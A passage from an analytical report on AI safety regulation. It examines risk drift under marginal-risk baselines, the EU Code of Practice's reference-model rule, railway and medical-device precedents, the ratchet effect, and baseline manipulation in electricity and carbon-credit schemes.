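| 10% | 2.59 times | 6.73 times | 3rd |

Part of the problem is that each permitted increase is a percentage of the previous model's risk. With 5 percent steps, the twentieth increase is two and a half times as large as the first. Koessler and colleagues recommend stating permitted increases in absolute terms for a related reason, because 5 percent more deaths from heart attacks is far worse than 5 percent more deaths from shark attacks. Limiting each step to 5 percent of the original risk would slow the drift, but the risk could still double over twenty generations.

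Risk can drift upward even if the rule permits no increase. Suppose the tests have a margin of error of 10 percent. A model that is 5 percent riskier than its predecessor will usually pass as equivalent, and so will the one after it. The same tests would show a clear difference between the first model and the fifth, so regulators can catch the drift with imperfect tests if they keep comparing new models with the first.

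The arithmetic describes what a rule permits and is not a forecast. Developers might improve their safeguards faster than their models become dangerous, and companies retire old models. There is also little evidence that drift is happening. Ziosi and colleagues present it only as a possibility, as do Alaga and Chen. But a developer that reported only the increase over its last model would not produce the figures needed to tell whether drift is happening.

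A forum post titled *marginal risk is bs* argues that the concept understates responsibility even when nothing drifts. Its example has three developers, each with an 80 percent chance of building a superintelligence able to kill everyone. Whoever gets there first has a 10 percent chance of having made it safe, and the outcome for the world depends on that system alone. The chance that at least one developer succeeds is 99.2 percent, so the chance of catastrophe is:

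0.9 × (1 − 0.2³) = 89.3%

With only two developers, the risk would be 86.4 percent, so each of the three can say that it adds 2.9 percentage points. Together, these marginal risks come to less than 9 points, out of a total of 89. The inputs are invented and extreme, but the same gap appears whenever one developer's model could do the harm that another's would have done. If regulators asked each company only for its marginal risk, they could add up all the answers and still miss most of the total risk.

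Alaga and Chen don't propose abandoning post-AI baselines. They ask developers to state which kind of baseline they are using, to be more open about what drives the risk, and to prepare to reduce the combined risk by the time it becomes unacceptably high. The last request is the hardest to act on, because no single company controls the combined risk.

### The European rule on "similarly safe or safer" models

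The EU Code of Practice, which the European Commission published on July 10, 2025, has a more careful version of this comparison. The text, reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, lets a developer skip some duties for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" compared with a *safe reference model*. The developer compares the models separately for each risk, so a model might qualify on the risk of cyberattacks but not on the risk of biological weapons.

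Comparing a new model with an existing one makes most sense when a company builds them together. The talk *The EU Code of Practice*, published by the research organization FAR.AI, gives the example of a company that trains three sizes of model at once, as Anthropic does with Opus, Sonnet and Haiku. If the company can show that the largest is safe and applies similar safeguards to the two smaller ones, it has little left to do for them.

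To qualify, a developer has to show that:

- it foresees no materially different way for the new model to cause the harm;
- the new model scores no higher than the reference model, within a negligible margin of error, on quick tests of both general ability and the particular danger;
- it knows of no other difference, in abilities, tendencies or safeguards, that could materially increase the risk.

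The developer may disregard a minor gain in ability that doesn't materially raise the risk. It must also leave a safety margin wide enough to cover errors in the tests and gaps in its knowledge of the reference model.

A model that qualifies doesn't need independent outside evaluators before release, and the developer doesn't have to give outside researchers free access to it afterward. If the model qualifies for every risk the developer has identified, the developer can also stop sending the EU's AI Office an updated report every six months. It doesn't have to publish a summary of its report either, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. The developer must still test the model itself, judge its risks to be acceptable, and justify the comparison in its report to the AI Office.

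These conditions guard against several problems with company baselines. The new model can't be noticeably more capable than the reference, so a developer can't use the rule for a model that advances the frontier. The developer must also know the reference model well, including its architecture and safeguards. The Code assumes a company has this knowledge of its own models and of any model for which it has the weights and other necessary information. A rival's closed model will rarely qualify, so a developer can't easily use a careless competitor's model as the reference.

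The reference model must also have gone through the Code's full risk assessment, with a large exception for models that were on the market before the Code was published. They can serve as references without that assessment unless there are reasonable grounds to think their risks unacceptable. A regulator might therefore accept a 2027 model because it resembles a 2024 model that nobody had assessed under the Code. The limit on capability reduces the danger, since a model accepted this way could be no more capable than one from mid-2025.

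The Code doesn't specify whether developers may chain comparisons from one model to the next. Suppose a company skips outside testing of model B because it resembles model A, then wants to use B as the reference for model C. B qualifies only if it has completed the full assessment. The company could argue that it has, with the reductions the Code allowed. But the Code refers to the "exempted and/or reduced parts" of the full assessment, which suggests that B completed only some of it. On that stricter reading, the company must compare C with A. The Code also calls for interpretation in light of its purpose, which favors the stricter reading. If the AI Office accepted the looser one, each link in the chain could add a minor gain in ability or a small undetected risk, and the table above would apply.

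If A later loses its status as a safe reference, for example after a serious incident, the developer has six months to find another reference for B or complete the steps it skipped. B can stay on sale during that time.

A separate provision does let rivals' models reduce a company's duties. A model is exempt from all of the Code's security requirements if it is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download. This makes sense because a thief gains little by stealing a model worse than one available for free. But this baseline rises with every stronger open-weight release, and the Code doesn't explain how to compare two models when each is better at different things.

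### The railway principle

GAMAB, the railway principle that a new system must be no more dangerous than the state of the art, resembles the EU Code's rule but is less prone to drift. Engineers apply it to the system as a whole (the "globally" in its French name), so a new metro line may have a riskier door design if better signaling more than offsets the added risk.

GAMAB is strict because it compares each new system with the state of the art. If one railway becomes safer, the next has to match it. A post-AI baseline loosens when a more dangerous model is released, because it includes the most dangerous model available. Applied to railways, the same logic would allow a new line to be as dangerous as the worst one in Europe. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that AI developers could commit to standards as stringent as "the current ecosystem baseline" and share enough information for others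 to do the same. Whether that would resemble GAMAB depends on whether the baseline means the best current practice or the usual one.

European railway law also limits which older systems can serve as a reference. Under the European Commission's Regulation 402/2013, on assessing risk when a railway changes, the older system must have proved acceptably safe in use and must still qualify for approval today. It must also have similar functions to the new system and run in similar conditions. Applied to AI, the approval requirement would remove the EU Code's exception for older models, because being older would not be enough to make a model a valid reference.

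The European railway standard EN 50126 also includes an absolute alternative to GAMAB's comparison with existing systems, called minimum endogenous mortality. It starts from the death rate of the age group least likely to die, about two in 10,000 a year, and allows a new transport system to add no more than a small fraction of that.

### Medical devices and chains of predecessors

The best measured evidence on approval by comparison comes from American medical devices. Under a 1976 law, a manufacturer can bring most moderately risky devices to market through the *510(k) route* by convincing the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the new device is "substantially equivalent" to a *predicate*, a device already legally on sale. The two must have the same intended use. If their technology differs, the manufacturer must show that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate and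 raises no different questions of safety. The manufacturer usually doesn't need to run a clinical trial.

A predicate can itself have reached the market by comparison with an earlier device, so chains of comparisons lead back to products sold before the law took effect, many of which the FDA had never reviewed for safety. Chen and colleagues describe the same weakness in organizations that compare an AI system with an older process, because people often regard a long-standing system as safe by convention, without data on its results.

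The best-known failure is the ASR XL, an artificial hip made by DePuy, a subsidiary of Johnson & Johnson. Its metal ball and metal socket rubbed together and shed particles that damaged the surrounding tissue. The FDA had cleared it without a clinical trial. *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, 2013) traces its predicates through 95 devices over more than five decades, including early metal-on-metal hips that surgeons had stopped using because too many failed. DePuy recalled the ASR XL in 2010, after British registry data showed that about 13 percent of patients needed another operation within five years. By then surgeons worldwide had implanted about 93,000 ASR devices of two related types.

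The case shows how a chain of predicates can hide a bad earlier device, but one notorious hip implant can't show how often this happens. Everhart, Sen and colleagues (2023) studied the 510(k) route as a whole in *Association Between Regulatory Submission Characteristics and Recalls of Medical Devices Receiving 510(k) Clearance*, published in JAMA. They used a text-reading algorithm to identify the predicates of 35,176 devices that the FDA cleared from 2003 to 2018, then checked for recalls up to the end of 2020, counting only the two more serious of the FDA's three recall classes. Manufacturers had recalled 4,007 of the devices, or 11.4 percent.

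Devices whose predicates had three or more ongoing recalls were 9.3 percentage points more likely to be recalled than devices whose predicates had none. That is an increase of about 80 percent over the average rate. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 2.8 to 15.8 points, because fewer than 1 percent of the devices had predicates with three or more ongoing recalls. Devices that cited more predicates also had slightly more recalls.

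More surprisingly, devices had slightly fewer recalls when even their newest predicate was older. In 2018 the FDA proposed steering manufacturers toward predicates less than ten years old, on the reasonable view that newer devices reflect better technology. But faults in an older predicate have had more time to come to light. This counts against comparing each AI model with the one released a few months before, which users have barely had time to test.

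The study can't establish that bad predicates cause bad devices. Some kinds of device are riskier than others, and for those kinds both the predicate and its successor will have more recalls. Recalls also depend partly on how closely a company monitors its products. The study did not measure whether risk grows with the length of a chain. Its results therefore support caution about the choice of reference more directly than they support the claim that risk accumulates over successive comparisons.

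There are good arguments for the route. Almost nine in ten of the devices in the study had no recall of the kinds counted, and many recalls involve faults that manufacturers can fix with a new label or a software update. Hall, a law professor who analyzed recalls from 2005 to 2009, found that fewer than 0.5 percent of 510(k) submissions had led to a recall in the most serious class. If every small change required a clinical trial, manufacturers would make fewer of them, including those that improve safety, and patients would keep getting the older version.

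The Institute of Medicine, which advised the US government on health, nevertheless recommended in 2011 that the FDA replace the route. It reasoned that a finding of equivalence is weak evidence of safety if nobody assessed the original device. But it said it was not calling the devices on the market unsafe. The FDA kept the route, though in 2016 it began to require full safety evidence for metal-on-metal hip implants.

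### How far the comparison carries over to AI

A 510(k) clearance lets a manufacturer sell a device, while the EU Code's comparison only removes some duties, and the developer must still judge the model's risks acceptable. The Code is also stricter about what counts as similar, since it doesn't allow a noticeable gain in capability. If a reference model loses its status, the models that relied on it lose their exemptions, whereas a device normally keeps its clearance after its predicate is recalled. The hip case is therefore a better warning about company frameworks in which low marginal risk can justify a release than about the Code. On the other hand, FDA staff decide whether a device is equivalent before anyone can sell it, while under the Code the developer decides and then explains its reasoning to the AI Office.

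Hip implants also fail one patient at a time, and registries count the failures. The chain that led to the ASR XL did great harm, but surgeons noticed, DePuy stopped selling the implant, and the FDA changed its rules. Successive AI models could become steadily more able to help with a biological attack, yet there would be no failures to count until someone carried one out. If the model used had downloadable weights, a recall would not remove the copies people already had.

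Comparing AI models with hip implants is unfair to AI developers in one respect. A developer can sometimes argue that its model adds no harm from misuse because similar models are already available. A hip manufacturer can't argue this, because a defective implant harms the patient even if other defective implants are on sale. The developer's argument also fails for bad medical advice and loss of control. For those dangers, an AI model is much more like the implant, and its similarity to an earlier model is reassuring only if the earlier model was safe.

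## Why a developer may hold back when today's practice sets tomorrow's requirement

Under the EU Code's "similarly safe or safer" rule, a company that makes one model unusually safe sets a harder comparison for its next model. This is a mild form of the ratchet effect, because the company can pick another reference model or go through the full assessment. Bhaskar's *The Ratchet Effect Re-examined* describes the classic case, in which Soviet planners raised a factory's target for later years if it met or exceeded its plan, which weakened the manager's incentive to produce more.

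### A small model

Suppose a developer is deciding how much outside testing to buy before it releases a model, and *s* is the amount in thousands of hours. Each thousand hours earns the company $10 million, because customers trust the product more and fewer people sue. The testing costs *s*²/2 million dollars. The first thousand hours therefore cost half a million, while the tenth cost $9.5 million, mainly because long tests delay the release. In millions of dollars, the developer gains:

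gain = 10*s* − *s*²/2

At any level of testing, a little more adds 10 − *s* to the gain, so the developer stops at *s* = 10.

Now suppose a regulator bases next year's requirement on this year's testing, so that each extra thousand hours adds $3 million to next year's compliance costs. If the developer values a dollar next year at 90 cents today, its gain becomes:

gain = 10*s* − *s*²/2 − (0.9 × 3)*s*

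The developer now stops at *s* = 10 − 2.7 = 7.3, which is 27 percent less testing than it would have bought with no rule.

The table shows how the choice of *s* changes with the speed at which the requirement tightens and with the developer's patience.

| Added cost next year per thousand hours | A dollar next year is worth 50 cents | Worth 70 cents | Worth 90 cents |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 9.5 | 9.3 | 9.1 |
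| $3 million | 8.5 | 7.9 | 7.3 |
| $6 million | 7.0 | 5.8 | 4.6 |

The company that plans furthest ahead holds back most on safety, even though people usually want AI developers to plan ahead.

The effect also grows the longer a raised requirement stays in place. The developer buys about 4,900 hours if the extra $3 million recurs for two years, about 700 if it recurs for four, and none if it recurs for five.

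The $3 million is an assumption, though, and a mild rule might cost much less. If the regulator required only as much testing as last year, the rule would cost this developer nothing, because it wants to buy 10,000 hours a year anyway. If the regulator required 20 percent more than last year, a developer looking two years ahead would buy about 9,060 hours in the first year and the required 10,870 in the second. Testing would rise 20 percent from the first year to the second, but the two-year total would be 19,930 hours, slightly less than the 20,000 the developer would have bought without the rule.

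Weitzman (1980), in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*, analyzed how an enterprise weighs higher rewards now against more ambitious targets later. His model covers many periods, with uncertain results and an explicit formula for turning past performance into new targets. In *The Dynamic Effects of Educational Accountability*, Macartney (2015) summarizes the prediction that people hold back by the same amount in every period if the arrangement has no end date, and looks for this effect in schools.

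### Why capable firms imitate weaker ones

The enterprise in Weitzman's model knows in advance how its target will change. In *Planning Under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect* (1983), Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole argued that planners usually don't commit in advance to how they will change targets. Planners instead look at how a firm performed, work out what it can do, and then set whatever terms suit them.

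An AI regulator could be in the same position. Suppose it can't tell capable developers, which could meet a strict standard cheaply, from weak ones, which could meet it only at great expense. If a capable developer does its best this year, the regulator learns what the developer can do and sets next year's standard to leave it no slack. If the developer performs like a weak one instead, it gets an easier standard that saves it $50 million next year, worth $45 million today. Pretending to be weak might cost it $20 million in lost sales to cautious customers. The developer pretends because that cost is less than the $45 million it gains.

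In the model of Freixas and colleagues, a capable firm also saves less by pretending to be weak when the planner suspects that many poor performers are pretending, because the planner then sets tougher terms for all of them. As a result, there is a middle range in which a capable firm pretends only some of the time. The weak firm has no reason to distort its performance, because the planner will leave it no surplus next year whatever it does.

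The planner can respond by paying more for good performance at the start, so that a capable firm usually loses more money by pretending to be weak. It can also set terms so demanding that the weak firm stops operating, so the capable firm has nobody to imitate. Freixas and colleagues show that this can be the planner's best choice even when it would want both firms to operate if there were only one period. For AI, the equivalent would be a standard that drives weak developers out of the market. That might be reasonable for developers of very dangerous models, but it would also leave fewer companies in a field that already has few.

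Laffont and Tirole (1985), in *The Dynamics of Incentive Contracts*, a working paper that Econometrica published in 1988, replaced the two kinds of firm with a continuous range of abilities. They proved that no reward scheme in the first period can induce all the firms to reveal how capable they are. In the testing example, a developer that cuts its testing from 10,000 hours to 9,900 loses only $5,000 this year, because the last hours were worth barely more than they cost, but it saves $270,000 in today's money next year. Holding back a little costs almost nothing, so every firm wants to look slightly less capable than it is.

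If firms' abilities differ only a little, the regulator's best scheme leads many of them to perform identically. Average effort doesn't necessarily fall. Under one set of simplifying assumptions, it stays about the same as without a ratchet, because the regulator anticipates that capable firms will hold back and makes the less capable ones work harder. This would be bad for AI safety if the most capable developers also built the most dangerous models, since those developers would be the ones making less effort.

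In this model the ratchet effect disappears if the regulator can promise not to use what it learns, because it then does best by offering the same terms in both periods. But Laffont and Tirole point out that one administration can't bind the next. Freixas and colleagues add that multi-year plans are costly to design and that a planner may later learn things it would be foolish to ignore. They also report a result by the economist Bengt Holmström that revising targets can work better than leaving them fixed, even with the ratchet effect. So a regulator may still be right to update its requirements even if it expects developers to hold back somewhat.

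### The North Carolina schools

If everyone holds back equally in every period, as Weitzman's model predicts, researchers have no group that doesn't hold back to compare them with. Macartney avoided this problem by comparing schools that faced the same targets for different lengths of time.

In the 1996–97 school year, North Carolina began paying a bonus to a school's principal and all its teachers if test scores beat a target. The state calculated the target from the same pupils' earlier scores, so that schools weren't punished for teaching children who had started out behind. This is close to a baseline set from a developer's own practice. When a school that ran from kindergarten to grade eight (K-8) raised its fifth graders' scores, it also raised its own target for those pupils in sixth grade. A school that ended at grade five (K-5) left the higher target to the middle school, so K-8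 schools had more reason to hold back effort in fifth grade.

The two kinds of school differed in other ways, since most K-8 schools were rural. Macartney therefore measured how much fifth-grade scores changed at each kind of school after the scheme began, took the difference, and subtracted the same difference for fourth grade, where the incentives differed less. The data covered about 849 K-5 schools and 97 K-8 schools from 1994 to 2005.

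On this measure, fifth-grade scores improved more at K-5 schools, by 4.7 to 5.9 percent of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely pupils' scores vary). That is substantial, given earlier estimates that teachers account for 8 to 15 percent of a standard deviation. The gap was larger, roughly 8 to 10 percent, among schools that kept the same grades throughout. Results were weaker for K-6 schools. Their gap with K-5 schools was 3.9 to 5.6 percent in the full sample, after adjusting for differences in pupils and schools, but it was not statistically significant among schools with stable grades. That group included only 36 K-6 schools, so the test had little power.

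Holding back seems to have reduced the schools' improvement but not eliminated it. With the same adjustments, fifth-grade scores rose by 8.8 points at K-5 schools and 7.3 points at K-8 schools, although the scheme may not explain the whole rise. Part of the gap also came from principals moving teachers between grades, but Macartney found that about half of the gap came from teachers who had stayed in the same grade, and concluded that effort was probably the main cause.

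The schools also show why a rising target doesn't always discourage effort. In simplified form, Macartney's model has two equations:

next year's target = *α* × this year's score

next year's score = *γ* × this year's score + next year's effort and ability

A school holds back only if a higher score this year raises the target by more than it helps pupils next year (*α* is larger than *γ*). If the two are equal, the school loses nothing by doing well. The state could remove the distortion by lowering *α*, but an easier target might also weaken the incentive to improve now.

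For an AI developer, *γ* is the share of this year's safety work that still helps with next year's model. A secure data center or an experienced testing team remains useful. A filter tuned to one model may not work on its successor, and hours spent testing the old model don't count as tests of the new one. A rolling baseline would therefore discourage testing more than it would discourage physical security.

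### Laboratory and workplace tests

*Competition and the Ratchet Effect* (2011), by Gary Charness, Peter Kuhn and Marie-Claire Villeval, reports a laboratory experiment on the effect. Participants played out an employment relationship over several periods, in which employers did not know how able their workers were. Ratchet effects were substantial without competition in the labor market but nearly disappeared with it, whether conditions favored the firms or the workers.

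The evidence from real managers is less favorable to the theory. *The Ratchet Effect* (Matejka, Mahlendorf and Schäffer, 2022) used nine annual surveys from 2011 to 2019 to study high-level managers and executives. Like earlier research, it found that companies raised targets after a good year. But managers who had done well reported that their next target was easier to meet, so the study rejected the ratchet hypothesis. In Macartney's terms, the targets rose by less than the managers' ability to meet them.

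The survey relied on managers' own judgments of how difficult their targets were, which may be inaccurate. Still, it suggests that a rise in a target after good performance does not prove that anyone has a reason to hold back. The finding was stronger where companies could make more credible long-term commitments, which fits the theory. A company that wants to keep good managers has a reason to let them benefit from their success, while a regulator under pressure after an accident may not.

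### How strong the effect would be in frontier AI

Nobody appears to have measured the ratchet effect among AI developers. The nearest theoretical work, *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025), models a regulator, a company that builds a general-purpose model and specialists who adapt it. It finds that a weak standard for the specialists alone can backfire, while suitable standards for both the company and the specialists can benefit both. But it doesn't cover the ratchet effect, because the regulator sets the standard before the company and specialists choose how safe to be, so their good practice can't raise it.

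California's SB 53 gives developers at most a weak reason to hold back, because a developer that improves its practice doesn't have to write the improvement into its framework. The slower route from voluntary practice to law matters more. Wildeford, in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, describes how workable practices become industry best practice, which legislators can then make binding, possibly with additional requirements. Best practice can also become the standard in negligence lawsuits. Gallagher explains that early AI laws took this route because legislators had to work with the industry's existing approach to get anything passed. A developer that introduces an expensive safeguard today can reasonably expect that it will be hard to drop later.

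However, a law based on best practice usually binds competitors too. A company that already has a required safeguard pays little to comply, while its rivals must still adopt it. The leading developer may therefore gain from a stricter rule, so it has less incentive to hold back than under a baseline calculated from its own practice alone.

#### Fixing the target for several years

A regulator can weaken the ratchet by measuring practice once and keeping the target for several years, such as five. But this gives the developer more reason to hold back in the measured year. In the testing example, each extra thousand hours in that year would raise costs by $3 million in each of the next five years, or about $11 million in present value. The developer would buy no testing in the measured year and 10,000 hours in each of the next four, for an average of 8,000 a year, only slightly more than the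 7,300 it buys under annual measurement. Alberta avoided this problem by using baseline years that were already over when it made the rule.

The promise also has to be credible. Bhaskar gives the example of Lincoln Electric, an American manufacturer with a reputation for never cutting its piece rates (pay per item) after learning how fast its employees could work. AI regulators are too new to have such a reputation, and they would find the promise hard to keep. A five-year target would cover many generations of models, and legislators would want to change it after the first serious incident. They might be right, but developers would then have less reason to believe the next promise.

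#### Competition between a few firms

The experiment suggests that competition could nearly remove the effect, but the comparison with AI is imperfect. Its participants competed in a labor market, where workers can often take their skills to another employer. An AI developer can sell safety to customers, but it can't switch regulators without leaving a market. Competition also rewards early release, which may matter more to many customers than more testing.

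Because there are only a few leading developers, each finds it harder to understate what it can do. Rivals and regulators can read the safety policies listed in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. If one company shows that a safeguard works at low cost, another with a similar model can't easily claim that it is impossible. But a few firms that watch one another could also settle on a modest standard without discussing it, because each would quickly see if another departed from it. Regulators would then learn little from comparing them.

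#### Staff turnover

A manager who expects to leave within a year bears little of next year's compliance cost, so has less reason to hold back. Turnover among managers therefore has the same effect as impatience in the table above. But founders and large shareholders often expect to stay for years, and they have more say over a company's safety budget. Researchers who move between AI companies also bring knowledge of what their old employer could do. Turnover among regulators gives developers more reason to hold back, since a new official may not keep a predecessor's promise.

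The pace of AI development may shorten developers' planning horizons more than turnover does. A company that expects the next two years to decide who leads the field will worry less about a requirement that takes effect in the third year, so the ratchet will give it less reason to hold back on safety. The same impatience may still lead it to neglect safety for other reasons.

#### Benefits from being seen as safe

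Reputation is probably the strongest incentive against holding back in frontier AI. If reputational benefits meant that each thousand hours of testing earned the developer $13 million instead of $10 million, the developer would do 10,300 hours even with the ratchet (13 − 2.7 = 10.3). Amodei's account of recruits who chose Anthropic for its responsible practices suggests that companies compete on safety to some extent. Business customers, insurers and courts may also reward a good safety record.

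These benefits depend on outsiders noticing the safeguards. Customers can read a published test report but can't easily tell how well a company protects its model weights, so reputation does less to encourage that kind of spending. Only practices the regulator can see raise a company's baseline, so a company could keep testing for 10,000 hours and report only the 7,300 that count toward its next requirement. The model would be just as safe, but the regulator would set the next requirement from a false record, and other developers might never learn what the unreported tests had found.

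## Baseline manipulation in energy, climate and banking regulation

A firm that holds back real effort to win an easier target has to accept worse performance while the regulator measures its baseline. It sacrifices much less if the measurement takes only a few days or if it supplies the figures itself. The evidence on how firms manipulate baselines comes from older rules on electricity, greenhouse gases, bank lending and air pollution.

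### Payments for using less electricity

When electricity is scarce, a grid operator can pay large customers to use less of it, an arrangement called *demand response*. The operator can meter what a customer uses but not what the customer would have used without the payment, so it estimates that amount from earlier use:

payment = price × (baseline use − actual use)

A customer can therefore earn more by using less now, or by using more while the operator is measuring the baseline.

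In 2007 New England's grid operator set a customer's initial baseline at its average use of grid power over its first five business days in the programme. After that, the baseline moved a little each day with recent use, except on days when the operator had accepted the customer's offer to cut back. Without this exception, a customer that made real cuts would have lowered its baseline. But the exception let a customer keep its first-week baseline indefinitely if every day it made an offer that the operator was almost sure to accept.

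*Order Assessing Civil Penalty* (2013), from the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates US wholesale electricity markets, describes how Lincoln Paper and Tissue, a mill in Maine that generated part of its own power, inflated its baseline. On each of the five days used to set the baseline, the mill turned its generator down by about 3 megawatts shortly before 7 a.m., when the programme's hours began, and bought the missing power from the grid until 6 p.m. The extra power cost about $10,000. The mill then ran its generator as usual and offered to cut its use almost every weekday at the lowest price allowed, $50 per megawatt-hour. Measured against the inflated baseline, its ordinary operation looked like a saving of about 3 megawatts. Over the next six months the mill received $379,016 without reducing its normal use of grid power.

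A larger mill, Rumford Paper, did the same on the advice of a consultancy, Competitive Energy Services. The consultancy's managing member told Rumford that the baseline week would cost about $120,000 in extra power and that the mill could earn this back within a week, according to FERC's *Order Assessing Civil Penalty* (2013) against the consultancy. The grid operator paid $36,193 for the first day. Consumers paid a total of $3.34 million for Rumford's nonexistent reductions, and $2.84 million of that went to the mill (FERC, 2013).

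The meter readings were all accurate. The grid operator and Constellation, the company that had enrolled the mill, had Lincoln's readings from the start, and neither told the mill that anything was wrong. The accurate data didn't help much because nobody was comparing the baseline week with how the mill normally ran. In January 2008 Constellation warned its customers that some of them might have increased their electricity use while the operator was setting their baselines. The next month the operator proposed raising the minimum offer price so that it would accept fewer offers and baselines would start changing again. The minimum soon rose to $121. FERC opened its investigation at about the same time as the proposal.

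The higher price ended Lincoln's payments within days, but it was a temporary fix. The operator said redesigning the baseline calculation could take several months to more than a year. The programme expired in May 2012 (FERC, 2012). By then FERC had also ordered grid operators across the country to explain how their methods would keep baselines appropriate.

Lincoln argued that no rule had defined "normal" operation or specified how to run its generator during the baseline week. FERC replied that conduct can be fraudulent without breaking a specific rule, and that Lincoln had only needed to operate as usual. Lincoln eventually agreed to a $5 million penalty without admitting or denying the allegations, according to FERC's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2016). Rumford agreed to a $10 million penalty, but it was bankrupt. Troutman Energy Report's *Rumford Paper Company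 Settles Market Manipulation Investigation* (2013) explains that FERC's enforcement staff accepted $3.04 million to cover both the penalty and the repayment, only $200,000 more than the mill had received.

#### The Baltimore stadium lights

A baseline can be even shorter than five days. In the mid-Atlantic region, the company Enerwise enrolled customers who promised to cut their electricity use in grid emergencies. It usually measured each cut against the customer's use in the hours just before and after the event, so using more electricity in those hours would make the cut look larger. On September 24, 2010, the grid operator announced an emergency that would begin in two hours. Witnesses then saw the lights come on at Baltimore's Camden Yards baseball stadium, although the Orioles weren't playing there that day.

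Stadium staff testified that Enerwise had told them to "turn on everything" they could before such events, according to FERC's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2013). They did so before a test in August 2009 and before all three emergencies in 2010. The stadium was adding to demand just as the grid was running short.

Nobody made money from the lights. The grid operator noticed the odd readings before it settled the 2010 payments and refused to use the same-day method for the stadium. Under another method, the stadium had still cut as much as it had promised. The $20,726 in unjust profits that Enerwise repaid came instead from enrolling the stadium on the assumption that two backup generators could run together, although Enerwise knew that they tended to shut down when run together. For the 2009 test, which Enerwise scheduled itself, it sent an engineer to bypass a sensor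 by hand so that both would run for the hour. Enerwise paid a $780,000 penalty without admitting or denying that it had broken the rules.

#### Why these cases don't give a rate

The true rate of cheating in such programmes could be much lower or higher than these cases suggest, because FERC's orders cover only schemes that somebody noticed and that its staff thought they could prove. They leave out honest customers and successful cheats. Inflated figures can also come from carelessness. FERC found that EnerNOC, another demand response company, had submitted overstated data for five assets without exercising due diligence.

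### Credits for destroying a waste gas

HFC-23 is a waste gas from making the refrigerant HCFC-22. The United Nations' Clean Development Mechanism let factories in developing countries earn credits for burning the gas and sell them to polluters in richer countries. Burning a tonne earned 11,700 credits, because a tonne of HFC-23 warms the climate as much as thousands of tonnes of carbon dioxide. The credits could be worth more than the refrigerant, so a factory could have reason to make HCFC-22 just to earn credits for burning the HFC-23.

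Munnings, Leard and Bento (2016), in *The Net Emissions Impact of HFC-23 Offset Projects from the Clean Development Mechanism*, explain how regulators set most of the baselines:

baseline = highest yearly refrigerant output up to 2004 × waste ratio

Regulators based a factory's credits on its highest annual output in the baseline years and its lowest annual waste ratio, capped at 3 percent. A factory with a peak output of 10,000 tonnes and a ratio of 3 percent could earn credits for 300 tonnes of HFC-23 a year, or 3.5 million credits. If it had raised its output to 12,000 tonnes in just one of the baseline years, it could have earned 4.2 million credits a year for the next seven or ten years. Raising the waste ratio in one year would not have earned it more credits, because regulators used the lowest year.

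The UN announced the programme in 2003, but the baseline years ran to the end of 2004, so factories had a year or more to inflate their figures. Munnings and colleagues cite earlier work by Michael Wara that found evidence of this inflation.

The incentive continued after the baseline was set. Using the projects' own data, Schneider (2011) found in *Perverse incentives under the CDM* that factories produced significantly less HFC-23 in periods when they could not claim credits for it. The campaign group EIA (2010) reported that refrigerant production in several plants matched the amount eligible for credits year after year. The World Bank, which had invested in the credits, defended the method.

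Outsiders could detect the pattern because the projects had to file monitoring reports. Carbon Market Watch (2011), another campaign group, says that it asked for the method to be revised, that a UN panel confirmed major loopholes, and that the scheme's board suspended the method in 2010. The revised version assumed a waste ratio of only 1 percent. The European Union stopped accepting HFC-23 credits from its companies after April 2013.

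#### A manipulated baseline that may have balanced out

The size of the damage is disputed. Munnings and colleagues estimated what 12 factories in China and Mexico would have emitted without the scheme, and compared this with the credits they received. In the central case, the factories received credits for 5,926 tonnes of HFC-23 that they would not have emitted without the scheme, about 14 percent of the total. But the baselines used the lowest waste ratio and made no allowance for growth, so the factories received no credits for another 5,941 tonnes that they destroyed, which almost exactly offsets the excess.

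That result depends on what the factories would have emitted without the scheme, and the central projection came from a single expert. If factories would gradually have started burning the gas even without credits, the scheme increased emissions by the equivalent of about 118 million tonnes of carbon dioxide. If none would have done so and output had kept growing, it reduced them by about 500 million tonnes. The study can't show that the scheme broke even, but it does show that a cautious formula can offset a good deal of manipulation. It also points to a drawback of the European ban, since a factory that can't sell its credits has less reason to keep burning the gas.

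#### Russian factories without safeguards

Russia provides a much clearer test because the rules changed while the factories were already earning credits. Two sites there produced HFC-23 and SF6, another potent waste gas, and earned their credits under a separate scheme called Joint Implementation. The two earliest projects first used the UN method, including its safeguards against producing extra waste. In June 2011 their operators dropped the safeguards and backdated the change to January 2010.

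Waste of both gases then jumped to unprecedented levels, according to *Has Joint Implementation reduced GHG emissions?* by Kollmuss, Schneider and Zhezherin (2015). Higher demand for the products can't explain the jump, because most of it came from a higher rate of waste. A third project never had safeguards, and its waste also rose once it could earn credits. At one plant, waste SF6 rose from 2 percent of useful output to 16.9 percent, Scientific American reported in *Carbon-Credits Scheme Linked to Increased Production of Greenhouse Gases*. Kollmuss and colleagues estimated the excess at 28 to 33 million credits, or 66 to 79 percent of all those issued for the periods without safeguards.

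One auditor confirmed the original documents for these projects, which stated that the factories were already burning some of their HFC-23 before the scheme began. A second auditor confirmed the revised documents, which stated that they had burned none, and also passed reports in which a factory had burned more gas than it had produced. International supervisors could have intervened only if the host country had chosen the stricter of two procedures, and only 3 percent of the scheme's credits came from projects that received such oversight.

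Of the same scheme's six largest project types, Kollmuss and colleagues rated only one as having high integrity overall, which was cutting nitrous oxide, another greenhouse gas, from nitric acid plants. These plants could also make large profits, because credits sold for more than €10 in mid-2011, while the most common kinds of equipment cut emissions for an average of about €1 to €3 a tonne. But nearly all of the plants were in the European Union, where regulators could compare them with 2007 EU guidance on the range of emissions per tonne of acid that a well-run plant should achieve. In a dispute over German baselines, a court accepted that plants would have begun cutting emissions anyway to meet limits that were about to take effect.

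This study also comes closer to a rate than a list of fraud cases can, because the researchers examined a random sample of 60 projects as well as the largest project types. They concluded that about three-quarters of the scheme's credits probably did not represent extra reductions. But this figure includes many projects that would have gone ahead without the scheme, so it isn't a rate of baseline manipulation.

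### Banks that measure their own risk

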